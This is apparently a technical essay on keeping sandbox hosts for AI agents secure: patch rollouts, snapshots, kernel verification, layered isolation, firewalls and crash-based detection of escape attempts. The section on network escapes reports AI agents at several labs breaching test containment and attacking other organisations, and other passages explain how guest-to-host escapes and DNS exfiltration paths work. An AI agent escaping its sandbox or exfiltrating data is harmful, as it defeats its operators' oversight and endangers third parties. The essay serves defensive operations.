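Customer communication was the weakest part of OVHcloud's rollout. The company had no public status page at the start because it didn't want to reveal the order of the reboots or encourage customers to try the exploit on hosts that were still vulnerable. *Januscape* (Bada, 2026) also stresses this deliberate silence. In one large region, OVHcloud left nearly 90,000 customers without an email because it feared a flood of support requests. A notice appeared in the customers' control panel only on the third day. In *Urgent*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer regretted learning from a client that OVHcloud had shut the servers down. Customers whose servers go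 down without explanation cannot tell maintenance from an attack, so the silence probably added to the load on support.

The report's introduction calls this a one-week operation, but its timeline runs to 19 July, eleven days after the first reboots. Bada and Baba Aissa also give eleven days. OVHcloud describes the impact as real but reasonable for the size of the task, and expects to repeat the procedure as more kernel flaws appear. Next time it wants to reduce the disruption, warn customers earlier and support them better. Levrard does not report any attack during the campaign, so nobody can tell whether the speed prevented one. The campaign did end the risk that a single customer could crash a host at will with a publicly available program.

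Smaller providers had an easier time, since a provider with few enough guests can move them all. Cyso Cloud's *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform* (2026) describes emergency maintenance across its platform on 7 July, and Claranet reported on 16 July that it had patched all its clusters without downtime.

### How sandbox lifetimes set the pace

OVHcloud's customers expect their servers to run for years, so the company could not wait for them to end before patching. Most AI sandboxes end by themselves, so an operator can patch a cluster of them without interrupting anyone by limiting how long each one runs.

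Suppose a cluster has 1,000 hosts and can spare 50 at a time. The operator patches it in 20 batches, one after another. A sandbox that started just before its host began to drain may use its whole permitted lifetime, so each batch takes that lifetime plus a reboot of, say, 20 minutes:

rollout time = number of batches × (longest sandbox lifetime + reboot time)

With a limit of 24 hours, the rollout takes 20 × 24 hours 20 minutes, or about 20 days. With a limit of one hour, it takes 20 × 1 hour 20 minutes, or about 27 hours. The cluster accumulates more than 10,000 exposed host-days during the longer rollout, compared with about 600 during the shorter one.

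Spare capacity determines the number of batches:

| Hosts out of service at once | Batches | Rollout with 24-hour sandboxes | Rollout with one-hour sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 41 days | 53 hours |
| 50 | 20 | 20 days | 27 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 10 days | 13 hours |
| 200 | 5 | 5 days | 7 hours |

Doubling the spare capacity halves the rollout time, but cutting the sandbox lifetime from 24 hours to one shortens it far more and needs no extra hosts. Reducing the reboot time from 20 minutes to five shortens the rollout by about 19% with one-hour sandboxes but only about 1% with 24-hour ones.

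The formula overestimates rollout time for long-running sandboxes, because a draining host still does useful work until its last sandbox ends. If start times are evenly spread and every sandbox runs its full 24 hours, a draining host is half full on average. The operator can therefore start draining more hosts before the earlier ones have finished, and complete the rollout in about 11 days with the same 50 hosts' worth of spare capacity. This requires the scheduler to send new sandboxes to patched hosts first.

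An operator can also shorten the limit for new sandboxes from 24 hours to one when a flaw becomes public, and restore it later. After a day, no 24-hour sandboxes are left. Even if the fixed kernel were ready immediately, waiting that day and then rolling out in 27 hours would take about two days instead of 20. If the operator is still waiting for a package, the change adds no delay, because the old sandboxes expire during the wait.

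The alternatives disrupt customers more. If the operator refuses all new work until the rollout ends, every host can drain at once and the whole cluster finishes in 24 hours and 20 minutes. If the operator stops sandboxes with short notice, 20 batches take less than seven hours, but agents lose any unsaved work.

### Long agent sessions and GPU hosts

A one-hour limit on sandbox lifetime does not suit an agent that works on a large program for several days. The agent can save its files to storage outside the sandbox and continue in a fresh one, but running processes and anything in memory are lost unless the agent's software can recreate them. Operators need to build in these saving and recovery steps before they impose a short limit.

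A few long sessions can hold up most of a cluster if the scheduler spreads them around. Suppose 5% of sandboxes run for weeks and each host has 20 sandboxes. If the scheduler places them at random, the chance that a host has no long session is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so nearly two thirds of the hosts cannot drain quickly. If the scheduler groups the long sessions together, they occupy only 5% of the hosts. The operator can then drain the other 95% on the normal schedule and use migration or an agreed interruption for the long sessions. Until they are patched, the hosts with long sessions need the most protection, because their guests share a host for the longest time.

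GPU hosts are harder to update. A guest usually controls its GPU directly, so the VMM cannot simply copy the GPU's state to another machine or save it in a snapshot. GPU jobs also tend to run for a long time, and few operators keep spare GPU hosts idle. *Live Update MC* (Graf, Matlack and colleagues, 2026) describes the orchestrator developers' plan to keep GPUs, network cards and disks working while the kernel restarts under a paused guest. But the code for devices that guests control directly was still under review in July. Until it is ready, GPU operators depend on software that saves its own progress at intervals, and a reboot can destroy any work done since the last save.

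### Snapshots bring back the old guest kernel

Snapshots let an operator drain a host without waiting for its guests to finish. The operator pauses each guest, saves it, copies the file to a patched host and resumes it there. A host with 100 guests of 4 GB each has 400 GB to move, which takes a little over two minutes on a 25-gigabit link running at full speed, and longer in practice. Open network connections may break, and the new host needs a compatible processor.

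The resumed guest runs on the fixed host kernel, but everything inside it is as old as the snapshot. AWS documents that a snapshot of a Lambda microVM contains the memory of all running processes, the disk with its installed packages, and open files and connections. The guest's kernel is also in that memory. If a snapshot predates the fix for Copy Fail, an agent can use that flaw to become root in the guest after every resume, even if the host is fully patched. The boundary between guest and host still holds, but the guest has lost a layer of protection that an operator may have relied on to deny the agent root.

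Many sandbox services start every new sandbox from one prepared snapshot. The operator has to rebuild this snapshot with the new guest kernel, or new sandboxes will still run the old one. Other snapshots store an individual agent's paused session. Replacing the kernel in these requires a reboot, so the operator has to resume the session, save its files and move them into a new guest. An expiry date on paused sessions keeps the problem small if the operator counts from the guest's last boot, because a session that runs for an hour a month can have a kernel that is a year old.

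A new VMM may also be unable to load an old snapshot. Firecracker (2024) introduced a version number for the snapshot format, separate from the program's own. Each release supports one format version and can load snapshots with the same major number and an equal or lower minor number. Before an upgrade, the operator can use command-line options to check which format version a Firecracker program supports and which version a given snapshot has. A security release that corrects a single check will usually leave the format unchanged, but an operator who has skipped many releases is more likely to have stored sessions that no longer open, which is another reason to update pinned versions regularly.

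The rules are stricter for downgrades. Firecracker 1.6.0 removed the option to write snapshots for older versions, so an operator who returns to an earlier release after a bad upgrade may be unable to resume sessions saved since the upgrade.

### Trial batches and stop rules

A faulty kernel can take down more of a cluster than an attacker would. Operators normally update a few hosts first and watch them, but a small trial misses most rare faults. If a new kernel crashes 1% of hosts per day, a one-day trial on 10 hosts has about a 10% chance of showing at least one crash. With 50 hosts the chance is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The trial should also include every type of server in the cluster, since some faults appear only on particular hardware.

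A successful trial does not prove that the rest of the rollout will go well. OVHcloud's Sydney region finished without incident, but hours later guests failed to restart in Europe, and corrupted data appeared a day after that. Both problems came from the reboot procedure, not the new kernel. A trial therefore has to cover the whole procedure, including starting, stopping and resuming real sandboxes afterwards.

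Each later batch needs a rule for when to stop. OVHcloud's first night suggests that 0.3% to 0.5% of hosts fail to restart for reasons unrelated to the fix. In the example cluster, that is three to five hosts out of 1,000, and usually none in a batch of 50. Three failures in one batch would be very unlikely at that rate, so they are a reasonable signal to pause. The normal rate may differ on other hardware, and an operator can learn it only from past reboots.

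How long the trial lasts should depend on what attackers can already do. If a temporary measure blocks the flaw, waiting a day or two adds little risk. If a working escape is public and nothing blocks it, an hour may be the right compromise. Smaller changes also need less testing. OVHcloud copied the Januscape fix into the kernels it already ran, so the rest of the code was familiar. An operator who moves to a new kernel series during the emergency takes on thousands of other changes.

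Regular practice reduces the risk more than any of these rules. Cloudflare reboots the servers of its worldwide network every month, according to its 2024 USENIX talk *Embrace Fleet Reboots and Make Them Boring*. It keeps separate reboot queues for different kinds of work, reboots when load is low, and prepares new kernels automatically so that one is always ready for the next reboot. Until 2018, according to the talk's slides, staff took a whole site offline, did various manual tasks, rebooted every server and hurried to repair the ones that failed before the region's users woke up. OVHcloud was closer to that situation in July, because it had never rebooted its whole fleet under such time pressure.

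Monthly reboots would have been too slow for the flaws of 2026. Kernel developers released fixes for three flaws that let code escape a guest between July and November (Januscape, PwnEscape and CVE-2026-99312), and a host on a monthly schedule waits 15 days on average for a fix. But an operator who reboots every month already has working automation, a known failure rate and few forgotten hosts, and in an emergency only has to run the same procedure faster.

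### Rolling back

Linux distributions normally keep the previous kernel on disk, so an operator can return to it if the new one has problems. The operator can also configure the boot loader to try a new kernel once and go back to the old one if the host fails to start. This saves a trip to the data centre, but a host that has gone back to the old kernel can look healthy even though it is vulnerable again.

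Rolling back a fix takes as long as rolling it out, because each host has to drain and reboot again. With 24-hour sandboxes, undoing five batches one at a time takes another five days. This is another reason to leave a gap between the trial and the next batch, and to stop early if results look strange.

Rolling a host back restores a flaw that attackers now know about. Before doing so, the operator should check whether a setting or filter can block attacks on it, and if not, should keep untrusted sandboxes off the host. If the update causes problems on only one type of server, the operator can roll back that type alone. If the cluster can do without the affected hosts, it is sometimes better to leave them switched off until another kernel is available.

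### Proving that the fixed kernel is running

A host with the fixed package installed may still run the old kernel, even after a reboot. The boot loader may select the old kernel by default, or the host may have fallen back to it after a failed start. A host that was in repair during the rollout can return later with its old, unpatched disk. Someone may also rebuild a host from an image that predates the fix.

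The most reliable remedy is to require each host to pass the check before it receives work. When a host starts, a small program reports the running kernel's exact version, the boot time, the VMM version and any live patches, which Linux lists under `/sys/kernel/livepatch`. The scheduler compares the report with a list of approved versions and sends sandboxes only to hosts that match. A host that fell back or returned from repair with an unapproved version stays empty until someone fixes it. The operator should also compare the reports with the full list of machines to find hosts that sent nothing because their reporting program is broken.

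The operator has to take the list of approved versions from the distribution's notices and raise the minimum version with each new flaw. Otherwise, the check will keep approving hosts that have become vulnerable. For example, a host on Linux 6.12.95 had the Januscape fix in July, but in November it needed 6.12.118 for the fix to CVE-2026-99312.

A kernel can have the right version number but lack the patch, so the crash test OVHcloud ran before its rollout is worth repeating for each kernel build.

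These reports are also unreliable if an attacker already controls the kernel, because the attacker can make it report any version. Many servers have a security chip, the TPM, that records a fingerprint of the kernel at boot and signs it. The scheduler can check the signed fingerprint to confirm which kernel the host loaded, but not whether someone has broken into the host since. A reboot removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but not changes to files on disk. If an exploit was public before the rollout reached a host, it is safer to reinstall that host from a clean image before it takes new work.

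## Limiting the damage when an escape comes before the fix

PwnEscape was in Linux for 18 years before anyone reported it, and patching gave hosts no protection from it during that time. An operator can only limit what an attacker gains by escaping through an unreported flaw. That depends on what the attacker's code is allowed to do on the host, whose data and credentials are there, what the host can reach over the network, and how long the attacker can stay.

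How well each protective measure works depends on whether the attacker controls only a VMM process or the host kernel that enforces the rules on that process.

| Measure | Still works if the attacker controls the VMM? | Still works if the attacker controls the host kernel? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confining the VMM process | Yes | No | Set-up for each guest, and testing at each upgrade |
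| Keeping credentials on another machine | Yes | Mostly | Another service to run and protect |
| Network limits on the host | Yes, if the VMM is confined | No | Legitimate traffic that the rules block |
| Network limits beyond the host | Yes | Yes | Looser rules, since they apply to the whole host |
| Separate host pools by level of trust | Yes | Yes, for guests in other pools | Spare capacity in every pool |
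| One customer per host | Yes | Yes, for other customers | Idle servers |
| Regular rebuilding | Removes the intruder later | Removes the intruder later, except from firmware | Hosts out of service |

### What the jailer would have changed

In November 2026 iTnews reported that Paulos Yibelo had extended PwnEscape into a full escape from a Firecracker microVM to root on its host. The demonstration ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer. Firecracker's developers advise against that set-up, but Crabbox, a sandbox tool that can use Firecracker, does not support the jailer yet, and its self-check rejects any configuration that includes the jailer.

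AWS describes the jailer as a "second line of defense" in case a user escapes from the microVM. It provides that defense when the flaw is in Firecracker itself, as with CVE-2026-5747. To get out of the jailed process, the attacker would also need a flaw in the part of the host kernel that the permitted system calls can reach.

PwnEscape is in the host kernel's network code, so an attacker can reach the kernel's memory without first taking over Firecracker. That memory also holds the records the kernel uses to enforce the jailer's restrictions, such as the process's account and permitted system calls. The jailer would still have weakened the demonstrated attack, which ended with the attacker's code running inside the Firecracker process. In a jailed process, that code would have had almost no rights, and the attacker would have had to change more of the kernel's memory to gain more. Each further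 change takes work and may crash the host, which gives the operator a chance to notice.

The information leak goes through the kernel's network code, so neither the jailer nor any other confinement of the VMM could have prevented it. Vercel confirmed the leak on its production hosts. A guest that can read the host's memory may find other guests' data there without running any code on the host.

The system call filter does not depend on the jailer, but according to Firecracker, debug builds and some experimental builds have no default filter. An operator who compiles the program should therefore check which kind of build is running.

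Confinement adds so little overhead that it is worth using even though a kernel flaw could defeat it. Like Firecracker, the microVM product BoxLite limits its host process. It filters the process's system calls, moves it to an unprivileged account and caps its memory and processor time.

### When two layers fail together

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through each of two layers in a given year. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through both is 0.01%. If 0.2 percentage points of each 1% come from a flaw that opens both layers, the combined chance is about 0.21%, or 21 times as high. The shared flaw accounts for nearly all of that risk, so fixing other weaknesses in either layer barely reduces it.

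The host kernel enforces all of a container's protections, so a single kernel flaw can defeat them together. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes CVE-2026-72018, which the security company XBOW found with an AI system. The flaw lets a program with network administration rights become root. Many privileged containers have those rights, and sandbox hosts often run their own network software in such containers. An attacker who reached one of these containers could use the flaw to get past its protections in one step.

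A microVM's second kernel helps against flaws that a program triggers through system calls. A developer at declaw.ai, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for agents, tested this after Dirty Frag became public. According to ShivamNayak11's *Dirty Frag*, the boundary held even on a deliberately unpatched kernel. This was a vendor's test of its own product, but the result fits how the layers work, because the exploit ran against the guest's kernel. The result does not apply to PwnEscape, which attacks the host kernel directly.

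How independent two layers are therefore depends on the flaw:

| Combination | Against a flaw in the VMM | Against a flaw in host kernel code that handles guest input |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM and jailer | Independent | Both rest on the host kernel |
| Container inside a microVM | The container may deny the attacker the guest root that the exploit needs | The same |
| gVisor inside a microVM | The attacker must first break the Sentry and then gain guest root | The same |
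| MicroVM inside a rented virtual machine | Independent if the provider uses a different VMM | The same flaw may exist in both kernels |

gVisor inside a microVM is the strongest of these on one machine. The hostile program deals only with the Sentry, so it does not control the guest's network driver or page tables. It has to find a flaw in the Sentry before it can try one in KVM. gVisor's *Production guide* warns of some performance overhead and suggests using gVisor where the exposure justifies it, for example on services that face the internet. In a microVM, the agent would pay that overhead on top of the virtual machine's own.

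Nesting one KVM virtual machine inside another adds less protection than it seems to. If the rented machine and the provider's host run the same kernel version, and the provider's configuration exposes the same code, an attacker who has used a KVM flaw to take over the rented machine already has a working exploit for the provider's host. Patching the two on different schedules doesn't make them independent, because neither has a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported. Only measures that run outside the compromised host are independent of its kernel.

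### Escapes that go through the network

So far, the known incidents at AI laboratories seem to have been caused more by the test set-up than by the virtualisation software. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breached containment during tests in 2026 and went on to attack other companies, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These accounts don't establish a cause for every incident. The virtual machine boundary still matters, because an agent escaped from QEMU in the Trail of Bits test.

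Hosted products can leave network paths open too, sometimes on purpose. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, has a mode that customers understood to cut off the network. The security company BeyondTrust found that this mode still allowed DNS, the system that turns domain names into IP addresses, and that an attacker could use it to communicate with the outside. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), Amazon considers this intended behaviour and directs customers who need complete isolation to a different mode. The damage depends on the permissions the customer gives the interpreter, which can range from reading one storage folder to accessing everything in the customer's account.

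E2B documents a similar exception. If a customer limits a sandbox to certain domain names, E2B also allows all traffic to Google's public DNS server, even if the customer has blocked that server's address. The customer can name other DNS servers or none. An operator should test network limits from inside a sandbox, because it may be able to reach destinations that are not on the allowed list.

Filtering rules on the host keep working if an attacker takes over the whole guest. They also keep working if the attacker takes over a confined VMM, but an attacker who controls a VMM running as root can rewrite them. A firewall on a separate machine, or in the cloud provider's network, keeps working even if the host kernel is compromised.

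A firewall beyond the host has to be more permissive, though. An intruder on the host can send packets under any guest's address, so the outer firewall can only limit traffic to the combined set of destinations that the host's guests are allowed to reach. If 100 guests each need two unique destinations and three shared ones, the outer firewall has to allow 203 destinations, although no guest needs more than five. Grouping guests with similar needs on the same hosts shortens the list. Whatever the guests need, the outer rules can still stop hosts from connecting to each other and restrict which requests they can make to the management service.

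### How Vercel Sandbox combines its layers

Vercel's design shows how far these measures go together. Customers' code runs in a Linux container, inside a Firecracker microVM with its own guest kernel, on a rented physical server. Vercel keeps the container only for developers' convenience and does not count it as a boundary. The other half of the design is a firewall that runs on the host. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains how it treats an outgoing request:

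1. The host redirects every outgoing TCP connection and DNS query to the firewall, whatever the settings inside the guest.
2. For an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the name of the destination, which the sandbox sends unencrypted at the start, and checks it against the customer's list of permitted domains.
3. It checks the numerical address against permitted and forbidden ranges. A customer can use these to block private networks.
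4. If both checks pass, the firewall normally connects the sandbox to the destination without decrypting anything.
5. If the customer has configured a credential for that destination, the firewall decrypts the request, adds the credential, encrypts the request again and forwards it.

For the last step, the firewall creates a certificate authority, which certifies the identity of servers, and makes the sandbox trust it. Each sandbox gets its own authority, which Vercel discards when the sandbox stops. The credential never enters the microVM, so a hostile program cannot copy it and use it later from somewhere else. The program can still misuse the credential while the sandbox runs, so customers can limit it to particular paths and kinds of request. Deno, which sells a similar sandbox, also keeps the real secret outside and inserts it only into requests to approved hosts.

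Customers can change the network rules while a sandbox runs. For example, an agent can download its packages first, then lose access to the package registry before any generated code starts. This helps because attackers can use an approved service as a way out. Tuttle mentions trusted package services that attackers turned into relays. However, someone has to know in advance what the agent will need at each stage.

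An attacker who gains root in the container or control of the guest kernel must still get past the microVM and the firewall. Controlling the host kernel removes both barriers, because the firewall runs on that kernel, and the credentials it inserts pass through the host's memory. Cybernews reports that Vercel's reward notice for PwnEscape described its impact as reading, modifying and running code across customers. Credential injection therefore protects well against a hostile guest but poorly against a hostile host, because it gathers many customers' secrets there.

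Vercel offers a way around this for customers who can run their own service. The firewall can forward selected requests to a proxy the customer controls, with a signed token that identifies the sandbox. The proxy decides whether to allow the request and adds the real credential, which never reaches Vercel's host. An intruder on the host could still send requests in the name of the sandboxes there, but only until the customer stops accepting their tokens. The customer has to keep the proxy available and secure, and each forwarded request takes an extra step.

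The design also relies on prompt patching because it has no second barrier against a host kernel flaw. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* reports that the company finished updating its kernels for another Linux flaw, CVE-2026-98432, by early November 2026.

### Sorting guests onto separate hosts

An intruder with full control of a host can read every guest on it, so an operator can limit the damage by choosing which guests share a host. The operator can divide the hosts into pools, for example one for the organisation's own scheduled jobs, one for agents that read arbitrary web pages and one for new accounts. An escape in the new-account pool then exposes only other new accounts, as long as the pools don't share credentials or a management network.

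Separate pools need more spare capacity, because idle hosts in one pool cannot take work from another. Suppose a cluster needs 900 hosts on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and keeps three standard deviations in reserve, for a total of 990. If the operator splits the work into four equal pools whose demand varies independently, each pool averages 225 hosts with a standard deviation of 15, so it needs 270. The total rises to 1,080 hosts, 9% more. The separation also depends on sorting jobs correctly, and a poisoned package in one of the organisation's own jobs puts hostile code into the most trusted pool.

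Giving each customer separate hosts goes further and also stops most side-channel attacks between customers. The price depends almost entirely on customers' size. If 500 customers each need a tenth of a host, they fit on 50 shared hosts but take up 500 separate ones. A customer who fills 20 hosts wastes less than one host to rounding, or at most about 5%. Providers can therefore offer separate hosts to large customers cheaply, while small customers need a strong reason to pay ten times as much. The operator has to rebuild a host before passing it from one customer to another, or an intruder who broke in during the first customer's use can remain and attack the second.

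An organisation that runs agents only for itself has no customers to separate, but it can still keep agents that handle payroll apart from those that browse the web.

### Rebuilding hosts on a schedule

Unlike the other measures, reinstalling a host from a clean image removes an intruder nobody has noticed. If the operator rebuilds every host once a week, an intruder who arrives at a random moment stays three and a half days on average. Daily rebuilding reduces that to 12 hours. The intruder can return through the same flaw but has to start again. Malicious changes to a server's firmware can also survive the rebuild.

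Short sandbox lifetimes speed up patching, but they also expose more sandboxes to an intruder on the host, which makes rebuilding the host more valuable. A busy host with room for 100 sandboxes runs 100 a day if each lasts 24 hours and 2,400 a day if each lasts one hour. With one-hour sandboxes, an intruder could see 8,400 of them in an average stay of three and a half days, along with any credentials they hold. Daily rebuilding would cut that to 1,200.

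Regular rebuilding takes few hosts out of service when sandboxes last one hour. Draining and rebuilding a host then takes about an hour and 20 minutes, if the rebuild is as fast as a reboot, so a cluster of 1,000 hosts has about eight out of service at any time on a weekly schedule and about 56 on a daily one. With 24-hour sandboxes, about 145 hosts are draining at once even on a weekly schedule, though they are half full on average. Operators with long sessions will probably have to rebuild less often, or combine rebuilding with their regular kernel updates.

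### Crashes as a warning sign

Attacks on this software fail more often than they succeed, and many failures are visible. Januscape usually halts the host. Tests of PwnEscape brought down a server and all its guests, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. AWS says exploiting CVE-2026-5747 can either crash the VMM or lead to an escape, so a crash that looks harmless may be a failed escape attempt.

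Most host crashes have ordinary causes, such as faulty memory or a plain bug. If each of 1,000 hosts crashes this way once every three years, the cluster has about one crash a day, which is too many to investigate in depth. The operator can collect evidence automatically from every crash and have a person look when the kernel's last messages mention KVM, vhost or packet handling, when crashes become more frequent, or when the same customer is repeatedly running on hosts that crash.

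The last of these signs can appear by chance. Suppose 10,000 customers each have sandboxes on ten of the 1,000 hosts, placed at random. After two hosts crash, about one customer will have been on both by chance. After three crash, the expected number of customers who were on all three is below 0.01, so any such customer deserves attention. This comparison works only if the scheduler records where every sandbox ran and keeps the records after the sandbox ends.

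The other records worth keeping are:

- The kernel's last messages and, where possible, a copy of its memory. Linux can start a small second kernel after a crash to save this copy. E2B notes that Copy Fail alters files only in memory, so the disk looks clean afterwards and a reboot destroys the evidence. The copy may hold customers' data, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.
- The reason why each VMM stopped, with its version, its guest image and the customer. A VMM that stopped because it attempted a forbidden system call should come first, since the cause is either a badly tested upgrade or someone else's code in the process.
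- The connections that the firewall allowed and refused for each guest, and any connection that the host itself opened to an unusual destination.

Hosts should send these records to another machine as they produce them, because an intruder with root can delete whatever is stored locally. An intruder can also stop the transfer, so operators should be as suspicious of a host that stops sending records as of one that crashes.

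Crash monitoring will miss an attack that succeeds without causing a crash. In Yibelo's demonstration, Firecracker kept running afterwards and the guest stayed reachable. An attack that leaks memory may not crash anything either. Such attacks are likely to be detected only through the network records or the intruder's later actions.

Many schedulers restart a crashed sandbox on another host, which gives an attacker a new machine for the next attempt. After a host crash, the scheduler should hold back the sandboxes that were on that host until the automatic checks have finished, or restart them only on a few hosts set aside for them. This will make customers wait longer after ordinary crashes.

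If the evidence suggests an attack, the order of the response matters:

1. Stop sending work to the host and cut off its network from outside, at the switch or the cloud provider's firewall, because an intruder may control the host's own firewall.
2. Save the memory copy, the logs and the list of sandboxes that ran there since the last rebuild.
3. Revoke every credential that the host or those sandboxes held, including the host's own access to the management service.
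4. Suspend the suspected account and examine the other hosts where it had sandboxes.
5. Rebuild the host from a clean image, and discard snapshots made on it since the suspected attack.
6. Tell the customers whose sandboxes were on the host what an intruder could have read.

If the operator rebuilds the host before saving anything, the host will be clean, but the flaw may remain unknown and the attacker can use it again on any other host. A saved copy of the host's memory may be the only evidence that shows the kernel's developers what to fix.
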